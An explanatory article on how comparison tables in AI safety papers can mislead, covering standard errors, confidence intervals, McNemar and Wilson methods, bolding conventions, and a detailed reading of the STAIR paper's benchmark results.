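# How benchmark tables in AI safety papers mislead, and how to check them

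## Reading a comparison table and its margin of error

A comparison table in a research paper shows how a new method performs beside existing ones. Each row is a method or model, and each column is a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers) or another measure of behaviour. The best number in each column, whether highest or lowest, is usually in bold. AI safety papers commonly rest their main claim on such a table, and readers tend to go straight to the bold numbers. This is risky because a different method might well come out best if the same experiment were repeated.

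The table below uses figures from *The Safety Operator* (2026), a paper on adjusting how strongly a language model follows its safety instruction. The arrows and bold type follow common convention, not the paper's own layout.

| Method | Attack success rate ↓ | Over-refusal rate ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 26.53% | **11.59%** |
| Original safety instruction | 13.81% | 19.59% |
| Adjusted safety instruction | **9.13%** | 20.92% |

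The top two rows are baselines, the existing options the paper compares its method with. The bottom row is the best trade-off among ten versions of the method. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests on which the model gives harmful output. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. A downward arrow means that lower is better. If a table also uses underlining, it usually marks the second-best result. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, states in a caption that the best result is in bold and the second-best is underlined. In the table shown here, the middle row would be underlined in both columns.

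The two bold numbers are on different rows, as is typical. Neither column means much without the other, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how suppressing unsafe answers more strongly often makes a model refuse more broadly, and its comparison includes an average of the two rates.

Metric names vary from paper to paper, and so does whether a higher score is better. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports a compliance rate on harmless prompts, where higher is better, instead of an over-refusal rate. If a table only says "refusal rate", whether a high number is good depends on whether the prompts were harmful. Papers also differ in how they decide what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a language model trained to label answers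 as harmful or safe, while *Fail-Closed Alignment* detects refusals by matching keywords.

### Why a score varies

A repeat of the test behind the 9.13%, using new harmful requests of the same general kind, would include a few more or a few fewer that the model handles badly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The printed score is only an estimate of the average over that population, which is the quantity of interest.

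The answers vary as well, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Some of those changes came from the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's. Changes in opposite directions also cancel in the average, so an overall score varies far less than the individual labels do.

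Training is also random, because a seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so a second run with a different seed gives a slightly different model. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, retrained models for five image, text and biology tasks, changing one source of randomness at a time over 200 seeds. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. The models were small by present standards, but the total variation was about as large as the individual published improvements on two of the benchmarks.

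An error bar covers only the sources of variation that were free to move when somebody computed it.

| How the error bar arises | Draw of test items | Sampling of answers | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, one answer per item | covered | covered | not covered |
| Spread of repeated runs of one model on the same items | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Spread of several trained models on the same items | not covered | covered | covered |

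The top row is the ordinary case. The standard formula covers variation in both the items and the answers because each recorded outcome is one random answer to one randomly drawn item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the total variance as the sum of data variance (from the items) and prediction variance (from the answers). Averaging several answers per item shrinks only the prediction variance. Wang criticises work that reports the spread of repeated runs as the whole uncertainty, because that spread leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the questions. No row of the table covers a judge that is systematically too lenient.

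### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

People confuse these three quantities constantly, and the differences are large. Take a model that gives the right response to 90% of 250 prompts.

The standard deviation describes how much individual items differ from one another, so adding prompts does not reduce it. When each outcome is 0 or 1 and the average is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

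The standard error describes how far the average typically lands from the score that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/250) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 86.3% to 93.7%. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

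If two such scores are independent and each has a standard error of 1.9 points, the standard error of their difference is √(1.9² + 1.9²) = 2.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.3, so the scores must differ by about 5.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold is slightly lower when one score is nearer 100%, where standard errors are smaller. The thresholds for other numbers of prompts, with both scores near 90% or both near 10%, are as follows.

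| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap needed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | ± 8.3 | 11.8 points |
| 100 | 3.0 | ± 5.9 | 8.3 |
| 250 | 1.9 | ± 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 440 | 1.4 | ± 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | ± 1.9 | 2.6 |

Some safety papers use small test sets. *Fail-Closed Alignment* measures compliance with harmless requests on 50 prompts from XSTest, a standard over-refusal benchmark, alongside 1,000 prompts from another set. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) measures attack success on 440 prompts and over-refusal on 100, so it measures the safety method's drawback about half as precisely as its benefit when the two rates are equal.

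Many published charts draw bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide as 95% intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, although viewers treat it as near certain. Checking whether bars overlap is unreliable because it can overstate or understate the evidence for a difference. When two one-standard-error bars of equal length just touch, chance would produce a gap at least that large between equally good methods about 16% of the time. For two 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

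Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless responses to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of policy-violating requests for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43%) for its predecessor, Opus 4. The caption explains the bold type but not the ± sign. If the margins are standard errors, they combine to 0.52 points, and the gap between the models must exceed 1.02 points to be significant at the 5% level. If they are 95% margins, it must exceed 0.52 points. The actual gap is 1.49 points, so the newer model leads on this test under either reading.

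### The paired comparison

The 5.3-point threshold is usually too strict, because methods in the same table have normally answered the same prompts and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A prompt that two methods both get wrong lowers their scores equally, so it doesn't help show which is better. A paired comparison uses only the prompts on which the methods disagree.

Let b be the number of items that method A gets right and method B gets wrong, and c the number for which the reverse holds. A's lead is (b − c)/n. To find its standard error, score each item +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, and take the standard error of those scores:

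standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose method A gets 235 of 250 prompts right (94%) and method B gets 225 right (90%). The table would show a four-point lead, with A's score in bold. If only A is right on 14 prompts and only B is right on 4, the standard error of the lead is √(18 − 0.4)/250, or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. If those counts are 20 and 10, the printed scores are the same, but the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3, which includes zero. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 37 prompts and the standard error would be 2.4 points, the same as the formula for independent scores gives.

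McNemar's test turns the same counts into a probability. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) gives the usual statistic, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of disagreements favouring each method. Under a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, a value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level. The statistic is 81/18 = 4.5 for 14 against 4, which is significant, but 81/30 = 2.7 for 20 against 10, which is not.

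When there are few disagreements, computing the coin-toss probability directly is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, does this, as does *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which gives small disagreement counts as its reason. For a split of 14 to 4, the probability that 18 fair coin tosses would be at least that lopsided in either direction is 3.1%.

Few tables print b and c, but a reader can still make a rough allowance for pairing. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, puts the correlation between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks at 0.3 to 0.7. With correlation r and equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is the single-score standard error times √(2(1 − r)). For two scores near 90% on 250 prompts, the gap needed then falls from 5.3 points to between 2.9 and 4.4. Wang's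 simpler rule, based on more than 100,000 model pairs, is that the standard error of a paired difference is about equal to the standard error of one score, which puts the threshold at 3.7 points. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the rule is a guess for attack success or over-refusal.

### Miller's advice and its uptake

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller of Anthropic, criticizes what it calls a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top result in bold without testing whether its lead is statistically significant. Its remedies come from ordinary experimental statistics. The paper recommends that evaluators report the number of questions and the standard error with every score, correct for questions that come in related groups, and ask each question several times and average the answers. To compare models, they should report paired differences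 with standard errors and intervals, and work out beforehand how many questions the comparison needs. In Miller's worked example, which assumes fairly well-behaved scores, detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 969 questions.

Collecting several answers per question can help a lot when a benchmark has few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller warns that lowering the temperature to make answers steadier is a poor substitute, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

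Wang later measured how much this advice helps. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two models at around 50% accuracy needs a gap of 11 points. Pairing alone reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4, without any change to the benchmark.

Two years on, some researchers have adopted these habits and many have not. *The Safety Operator* gives 95% intervals for its scores and for their differences from the baseline. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test and releases the item-level scores of all 19 models, so anyone can count the disagreements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a small drop in factual accuracy as "within error bars". Arawjo welcomes the spread of error bars in developers' charts but finds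 that most show standard errors, often without a label. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, calls adoption "uneven".

### Small benchmarks

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable near 0% and 100%, which is where good scores lie in safety work. *IndicGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety model for Indian languages, reports an over-refusal rate of 0.00% on XSTest, in bold. For p = 0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. A model whose true over-refusal rate is 1% has a 37% chance of refusing none of 100 prompts.

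In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results from known true scores and counted how often the usual 95% intervals contained the true score. The 1.96 in those intervals depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did worse. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

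They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which collects all the true rates under which the observed score would be unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 49 right out of 50, the usual interval runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%, while Wilson's runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. For zero out of n, the upper end of Wilson's interval simplifies to 3.84/(n + 3.84). XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so refusing none of them is compatible with a true over-refusal rate of up to 1.5%. If *IndicGuard* used the full set, that is still a very good result.

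The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which treats every true rate as equally plausible at first, then updates on the observed successes and failures. For zero out of 250, its upper end is also about 1.5%. For paired comparisons on small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that keeps the pairing.

Miller recommends the central limit theorem and Bowyer and colleagues advise against it, but their practical disagreement is narrow. Miller has in mind benchmarks with many questions, where the two methods give nearly the same interval. For a score of 90% on 250 prompts, the Wilson interval is 85.7% to 93.1%, and the central limit theorem gives 86.3% to 93.7%. The Wilson interval is the better default for safety tables because it takes no extra effort and still works when the rate is near zero.

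### When a difference is not significant

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal. In the example with b = 20 and c = 10, the interval for A's lead ran from −0.3 to 8.3 points. That result is compatible with no difference and also with a lead of eight points, which would matter a great deal. It is implausible, though, that B is better by more than a fraction of a point. It is fair to call such a result unresolved, but not a tie. Statisticians dispute whether a 5% cutoff should decide anything, but the interval is informative either way.

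Whether a lead is statistically significant depends on the size of the benchmark as well as the size of the lead. *Latent Cache Flow* tests ways for models to communicate without text. One version leads its competitor by 1.8 points on a benchmark of 500 questions, which is not significant. Another version leads by only 1.4 points, but on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and that lead is significant (p < 0.001). The top model in a table may also not be significantly better than the ones just below it. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a 268-question test of research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 20.1%. By McNemar's test, its lead over GPT-5.2, at 10.6%, was significant, but its leads over the models at 18.4% and 17.9% were not.

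In safety papers, a non-significant difference is most likely to be mistaken for no difference in the over-refusal column, where authors often want to show that nothing got worse. On 100 harmless prompts, a rise from 10% to 15% would generally not be statistically significant, even with Wang's allowance for pairing. To support a claim that over-refusal did not increase, the authors would have to name the largest rise they could accept and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If that limit were two percentage points and both methods scored exactly 10%, the test would need roughly 860 prompts.

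## When the bold number is not the best number

Authors sometimes print their own method's number in bold even though a competitor's number in the same column is slightly better. In the made-up table below, three methods respond to the same 500 prompts, and the score is the share of correct responses.

| Method (constructed) | Right responses | Score ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 420 of 500 | 84.0% |
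| Competitor | 458 of 500 | 91.6% |
| New method | 456 of 500 | **91.2%** |

By the printed numbers, the competitor got two more prompts right than the new method, so a claim that the new method has the highest score is false. A reader who looks only at the bold will wrongly conclude that the new method did best.

The competitor's higher score doesn't show that it is better, either. Suppose that both methods get 436 prompts right and 22 wrong. Of the other 42, the new method alone gets 20 right and the competitor alone gets 22 right. McNemar's test compares those two counts and gives a p-value of about 0.9, meaning that two equally good methods would split 42 disagreements at least this unevenly about 90% of the time. Only a 21 to 21 split is more even. The competitor's lead is 0.4 points with a standard error of √(42 − 4/500)/500, or 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 2.9.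 If the lead and the rate of disagreement stayed the same, the test would need about 20,000 prompts for the interval to exclude zero.

Papers seldom print the disagreement counts, but a reader can do without them here. A lead of 0.4% on 500 prompts is two prompts. The evidence for that lead is strongest if the methods disagree on only two prompts, both in the competitor's favour. Even then the p-value is 50%, because two coin tosses land the same way half the time. If all the disagreements favour one method, five give a p-value of 6.3% and six give 3.1%. So when each method answers each item once, a lead of five items or fewer cannot be significant at the 5% level in the exact version of the test, however large the benchmark is.

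Both methods clearly beat the original model, by 7.2 and 7.6 points. A lead of about 4 points would be significant even in an unpaired test. The accurate choice is therefore to bold both 91.2% and 91.6%, with a caption such as "Bold: the highest score and any score not significantly different from it." Bolding only the competitor's score would be correct if the caption defined bold as the highest printed score, but many readers would take it as evidence of a real difference.

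The wording of a claim matters as much as which number is bold. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) lists "our method is better" among the common pitfalls in forming a hypothesis. It calls "better" and "outperforms" too vague to test, and recommends specifying where, how and why a method works. The constructed results do support one specific claim, that the new method is at most three points worse than the competitor, provided the authors chose the three-point limit in advance. If the new method were also much cheaper to run, that could be a good reason to use it.

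### What the bold might mean

A puzzling bold number may be correct under a rule that the reader has missed. These are the main possibilities.

| Explanation | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Lower is better | The bold number is the smallest in its column, and the measure is a rate of error, harm or refusal |
| Rounding | The printed numbers are equal, or have different numbers of decimal places |
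| Bold means "ours" | The authors' whole row is bold, even in columns where their method clearly loses |
| Bold covers every method within the margin of error | Several numbers in a column are bold, always including the best one |
| Bold marks the best in a group | Headings or lines divide the table, and each part has its own bold number |
| Bold is only for methods that meet a limit | Every better number without bold belongs to a method that fails on some other measure |
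| A slip | The bold follows one rule everywhere except in one or two cells |

Rounding two scores to the same precision can make them equal but cannot reverse their order, so it doesn't explain why a bold score is lower than a competitor's. It can explain why only one of two equal-looking scores is bold, but not when both come from a single run of 500 prompts. Each prompt is then worth 0.2 points, so scores that match to one decimal place come from equal counts. Mixed precision is more of a problem because it can reverse the order. Authors often copy a competitor's score from its original paper, and if that paper rounded 91.6 to 92, bolding 91.7 beside it would be correct.

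The margin-of-error rule, which bolds every score within the margin of error of the best one, is also easy to rule out. The best score in a column always meets that condition, so a plain number can't beat a bold one in a column that follows the rule.

In the constructed table, the arrow rules out "lower is better", the matching decimal places rule out rounding, the unbolded 91.6% rules out the margin-of-error rule, and there are no groups. The bold could still mark "ours", reflect a limit on some measure that the table doesn't show, or be a mistake. One column is not enough to tell which. With more columns, the reader could look for one in which the new method loses badly. If the new method's number is bold there too, the bold is only a label for the authors' method. If the winner's number is bold instead, a mistake in the first column becomes more likely.

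### Bold for methods that stay within a limit

Research on safe reinforcement learning has good reason to leave the highest number unmarked. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. In the safe version it also incurs a cost when it violates a safety constraint, and the aim is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit κ:

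maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ κ.

"Offline" means that the agent learns only from recordings of earlier behaviour and cannot try things out for itself.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares seven methods on tasks of this kind. It divides each agent's cost by the limit, so a normalised cost above 1 is a violation. According to the table's caption, bold marks safe agents, whose normalised cost is below 1, grey marks unsafe agents, and blue marks the safe agent with the highest reward. A bold number in this table is therefore not necessarily the best one. The results for CarGoal1, a task with a simulated car, are shown below, sorted by reward.

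| Method | Reward ↑ | Cost ↓ (limit 1) | Mark under the caption's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.79 | 1.42 | grey |
| CDT | 0.66 | 1.21 | grey |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.61 | 1.13 | grey |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.47 | 0.78 | bold and blue |
| BC-All | 0.39 | 0.33 | bold |
| COptiDICE | 0.35 | 0.54 | bold |
| BC-Safe | 0.24 | 0.28 | bold |

The three highest rewards are rightly shown in grey. CPQ got the highest reward by exceeding the limit by 42%, which the task forbids. BCQ-Lag has the fourth-highest reward and is the best agent for anyone with this safety requirement.

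The best agent that meets a cost limit may still perform poorly. On CarButton2, a harder task, six of the seven methods broke the limit, and CPQ's cost was more than twelve times the limit. The only safe agent was BC-Safe, which imitates only recorded runs that met the constraints. Its reward was −0.01, on a scale where 0 is the lowest reward on record for the task.

A strict cutoff can also make a small difference look large. CDT averaged a reward of 0.48 and a cost of 1.01 over the SafetyGym tasks, while BC-Safe averaged 0.27 and 0.60. Only BC-Safe was below the cost limit of 1, so it is shown in blue, while CDT is shown in grey for exceeding the limit by 0.01. Each task's figures average three training seeds, three cost limits and 20 test episodes, and the table has no error bars, so CDT's true average could easily be below 1. The individual tasks are more informative. CDT exceeded the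 limit on 9 of the 15 and BC-Safe on 2, so the average makes CDT look closer to safe than it usually was.

Tables about language models could use the same kind of rule. In the comparison from *The Safety Operator*, the model with no safety instruction refused the fewest harmless requests but gave harmful output most often. If only methods with an attack success rate below 15% could be bolded for over-refusal, the bold would move from that model to the original safety instruction. With a limit of 10%, it would move to the adjusted instruction. Because the limit determines which method is bolded, authors should set it before they see the results and print it in the caption.

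### Slips

Some bold numbers are probably mistakes. Authors who rerun a competitor shortly before a deadline can easily update its score and forget to move the bold. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective errors in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Of these, 9.3% were in tables or figures, or about four for every ten papers. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the flagged errors in a sample of 60 papers. Most errors were minor, such as a robotics paper that gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. The audit didn't count misplaced bold separately, so it shows that mistakes are a plausible explanation but not how common misplaced bold is.

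Open reviews, errata and code repository issues seem to contain no confirmed case of a misplaced bold number in a published AI safety paper. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because few authors would publish a correction just to fix bolding, and nobody appears to have searched these records systematically.

Anyone who suspects that the wrong number is bold should check the PDF, because software that converts papers to plain text often loses bold type. This can hide a bolding error or make a correct table look wrong. Bianchi and colleagues had similar trouble with formulas. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker reported the correct formula as an error. If the PDF shows the same problem, earlier versions of the paper may show whether a number changed but the bolding didn't. Preprint servers often keep the source files too, which show the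 command that makes a number bold.

A misplaced mark can mislead software as well as people. In *HighlightBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images, to find the largest value in a table column. They made seven versions of each table with the same numbers: one with no marks, three with bold, underlining or a coloured highlight on the correct cell, and three with the same marks on a wrong cell. Compared with the unmarked version, marks on the correct cell raised the model's accuracy and marks on a wrong cell lowered it. In most of its failures, the model gave a wrong value from a marked cell.

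When Wang and colleagues asked the same model for the value in a given row and column, its accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.5% in all seven versions, so misreading the table was not the cause. They tested only this one model in this way, and stronger models may be less easily misled. Still, anyone who asks a model which method won should also ask for the numbers in that column.

### Marking rules that allow for uncertainty

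*Naive Automated Machine Learning* (Mohr and Wever, 2021), an older paper on a different subject, has an unusually complete rule for marking results. It compares programs that automatically choose and tune a learning algorithm for a given dataset. Mohr and Wever ran every program on ten random splits of each dataset into training and test data, and they report average error rates, so lower is better. Bold marks the lowest average. Underlining marks any result that is less than 0.01 from the lowest or not significantly different from it under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test based on the ranks of the differences. Further symbols show where an established program is better or worse than the paper's simple method by a difference that is both statistically significant and at least 0.01.

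Each row of the table covers two software libraries, WEKA and scikit-learn, and the rule applies to each library separately. The error rates on dataset 1457 are as follows.

| Library | Established programs | Simple method, basic version | Simple method, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEKA | 0.29 and 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.24** |
| scikit-learn | 0.20 | 0.23 | **0.16** |

In the original these are a single row, in which 0.24 is bold although three other numbers are lower. The bolding is correct because all three belong to the other library. But Mohr and Wever explain the marks in the body of the paper and put the table in an appendix, with a caption that mentions only error rates, standard deviations and libraries. A reader who goes straight to the table would have to guess what the marks mean.

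The underline also has a weakness, because it covers two different situations. One program may be reliably worse than the best by an amount too small to matter. Another may be worse by several points, but with results that vary so much across splits that the test can't establish whether the difference is real. A reader could treat the first program as equivalent to the best, but the second might be much worse. Mohr and Wever acknowledge that a difference below 0.01 can matter, but say they ignore such differences to give their symbols for improvement more weight. Separate marks would have distinguished differences too small to matter from those too uncertain to call.

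A rule that bolds every method statistically indistinguishable from the best will bold more methods when the test is small. If the constructed comparison had used 50 prompts, with 42, 46 and 46 right, the original model would have trailed by four prompts, or eight percentage points. A four-prompt gap cannot be significant, so all three methods would be in bold. The caption therefore needs to give the number of test items as well as the rule. A method just outside the bold group is significantly worse than the top one but may not be significantly worse than the lowest-scoring method inside the group, so the edge of the group does not separate good methods from bad ones.

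Most tables bold the highest number, and some authors do this even when a competing model beats their own. In their main results, Wang and colleagues compare their own pipeline with eight existing models. On computer-generated tables, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 73.9% overall and their pipeline scores 72.3%, so they bold Gemini's score. On tables from real papers, their pipeline leads by 77.1% to 75.3%, so they bold its score.

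The two bold numbers correctly mark the highest scores, but neither establishes which system is better. With 1,015 questions about the computer-generated tables and 2,268 about the real ones, the gaps would have to reach about 3.9 and 2.5 points to show a difference if the scores were independent. The actual gaps are 1.6 and 1.8 points. A paired comparison of the two systems' answers to each question might be sensitive enough to settle the result on real tables. But those questions come in groups of eight or nine about the same image, and related questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Both leads remain unresolved until someone counts the systems' disagreements image by image.

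## STAIR: ten benchmark columns read cell by cell

A single results table can hold clear leads, exact ties and gaps of one prompt, all marked in the same bold type. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training language models to reason about safety, and its main table contains all three. The authors write that the table "shows the superiority of STAIR", which is true for some columns but not others. Simple arithmetic on the printed percentages is often enough to tell which.

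Zhang and colleagues first posted the STAIR paper in February 2025. After peer review, it appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which also chose it for an oral presentation. The numbers in the main table are the same in both versions.

### How STAIR works

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests with an immediate apology. An attacker who gets the model past its first few words may then get a harmful answer. STAIR trains the model to write a step-by-step analysis of the request before it answers. Zhang and colleagues apply it to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B.

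They begin by fine-tuning the model on nearly 20,000 step-by-step answers written by GPT-4o. The result is called STAIR-SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. Three rounds of self-improvement follow. In each round the model generates a tree of alternative reasoning steps for every training prompt, then rates its own final answers for helpfulness (H) and safety (S), each on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward combines the two ratings:

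R = S × H + 2S = S(H + 2)

Because H + 2 is always positive, every safe answer earns a positive reward and every unsafe answer a negative one. A bare refusal of a harmful request, with S = 1 and H = −1, earns 1. Detailed harmful instructions, with S = −1 and H = 1, earn −3, so being more helpful lowers the reward for an unsafe answer.

Averaging the rewards back through the tree shows which reasoning steps tend to lead to good answers. The model then learns from pairs of better and worse steps through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

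The table has a row for STAIR-SFT and one for the model after each round. It compares them with six baselines:

- the original model
- the original model prompted to reason step by step
- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- plain DPO
- SACPO, a two-step form of DPO meant to balance safety and helpfulness
- Self-Rewarding, in which a model trains on answers that it has generated and rated itself

### Counting column winners

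Higher is better in all ten columns. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Its goodness score is 1 minus the graded harmfulness of the response. The next three columns show refusal rates on harmful prompts: XSTest, highly toxic user messages from WildChat, and questions that invite stereotyping.

The other six columns cover general performance: factual accuracy (SimpleQA), privacy awareness (InfoFlow), robustness to misleading changes in the input (AdvGLUE), school mathematics (GSM8k), win rate against GPT-4 (AlpacaEval), and helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH). The results for Llama-3.1-8B follow.

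| Column | Best baseline | Best earlier STAIR version | Final STAIR | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.7264 (SACPO) | 0.7973 (round 2) | 0.8798 | Final STAIR |
| XSTest | 99.00% (Self-Rewarding) | 96.50% (round 2) | 99.00% | Final STAIR and Self-Rewarding |
| WildChat | 58.45% (SACPO) | 68.95% (round 2) | 69.86% | Final STAIR |
| Stereotype | 97.89% (plain DPO) | 97.89% (round 1) | 96.84% | Plain DPO and STAIR round 1 |
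| SimpleQA | 4.72% (fine-tuning) | 6.31% (STAIR-SFT) | 6.38% | Final STAIR |
| InfoFlow | 0.7134 (fine-tuning) | 0.7998 (round 1) | 0.7395 | STAIR round 1 |
| AdvGLUE | 66.27% (plain DPO) | 70.57% (STAIR-SFT) | 69.20% | STAIR-SFT |
| GSM8k | 88.10% (Self-Rewarding) | 87.26% (round 2) | 87.64% | Self-Rewarding |
| AlpacaEval | 26.41% (Self-Rewarding) | 36.24% (round 2) | 38.66% | Final STAIR |
| HHH | 85.21% (SACPO) | 87.09% (round 2) | 85.66% | STAIR round 2 |

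The final version of STAIR has the sole highest score in four of the ten columns and ties for the highest in one other. Earlier STAIR versions lead three columns, plain DPO and an earlier STAIR version tie for the lead in one, and Self-Rewarding leads on GSM8k.

According to the caption, bold marks the best result and underlining the second best. Zhang and colleagues follow that rule on GSM8k, where they bold Self-Rewarding's score rather than their own. Readers should check the other marks in the PDF. The count above relies only on the numbers.

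### Four rows from one method

Four of the ten rows are versions of STAIR, which makes it more likely that one of them has the bold number in a column. If all ten models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a STAIR version would have the highest score 40% of the time, or in an average of four of the ten columns. If the table included only the final version and the same six baselines, STAIR would have the highest score 14% of the time, or in an average of 1.4 columns.

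The true advantage is smaller than that, because each version is trained from the one before and they tend to do well or badly on the same items. The highest of four noisy scores is still too high on average. The comparison is also uneven because Self-Rewarding went through three rounds of training as well but has only one row.

How much this matters can be checked by counting the winners in different ways.

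| Comparison | Leads alone | Ties | Trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final STAIR against all nine other rows | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Final STAIR against the six baselines | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Best STAIR version in each column against the six baselines | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The middle row is the fairest, since a user can deploy only one model and the last round is the natural choice. The extra versions changed only one result, turning a loss on the stereotype column into a tie. The final version also gets less credit because of them. It beats every baseline on InfoFlow, AdvGLUE and HHH, but an earlier version has the best score in each of those columns.

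The extra rows make some of STAIR's leads look larger. On HHH, its lead over the best baseline is 1.88 points in round 2 but only 0.45 in the final version. On InfoFlow, the lead shrinks from 0.086 to 0.026.

Printing the earlier versions is useful because it shows what each round of training does. The InfoFlow score falls from 0.7998 after round 1 to 0.7700 and then 0.7395, while resistance to jailbreaks keeps rising. STAIR could have kept this information by putting the earlier versions in a separate table or by leaving them out of the bolding.

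STAIR does better with Qwen-2-7B. The final version has the sole highest score in eight of the ten columns and beats all six baselines in nine, though some of those leads are tiny, such as 0.7644 against 0.7628 on InfoFlow. In the tenth, GSM8k, the original model with a step-by-step prompt scores 88.10% and STAIR scores 85.75%. Success with a second model is better evidence than more wins with the first would be, because it required training everything again from a different starting point.

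### Turning percentages back into counts

Counting wins gives a lead of one prompt the same weight as a lead of a hundred. The table has no error bars, but readers can work out from many of its percentages how many items were tested.

The stereotype column includes the scores 97.89%, 96.84% and 94.74%. The failure rates are 2.11%, 3.16% and 5.26%, which are in the ratio 2:3:5, so one failure is worth about 1.053 points, or 1/95 of the total. All the other scores in the column, for both Llama and Qwen, also match a whole number of prompts out of 95.

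A score of p% printed to two decimal places fits a test of n items if some whole number k makes 100k/n round to p. One score may fit many values of n, but a whole column usually fits few. Multiples of the true size also fit (190 prompts would work here if every count were even), so the method gives the smallest plausible size. It stops working above 10,000 items, because every two-decimal percentage then fits.

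The XSTest scores move in steps of half a point, which implies 200 prompts. Zhang and colleagues report 219 prompts for WildChat in an appendix, and GSM8k's standard test set has 1,319 problems. With these totals, the gaps between scores can be written as counts.

| Column | Items | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 95 | Plain DPO, 93 | Final STAIR, 92 | 1 |
| XSTest | 200 | Final STAIR, 198 | Self-Rewarding, 198 | 0 |
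| WildChat | 219 | Final STAIR, 153 | STAIR round 2, 151 | 2 |
| WildChat | 219 | Final STAIR, 153 | SACPO, 128 | 25 |
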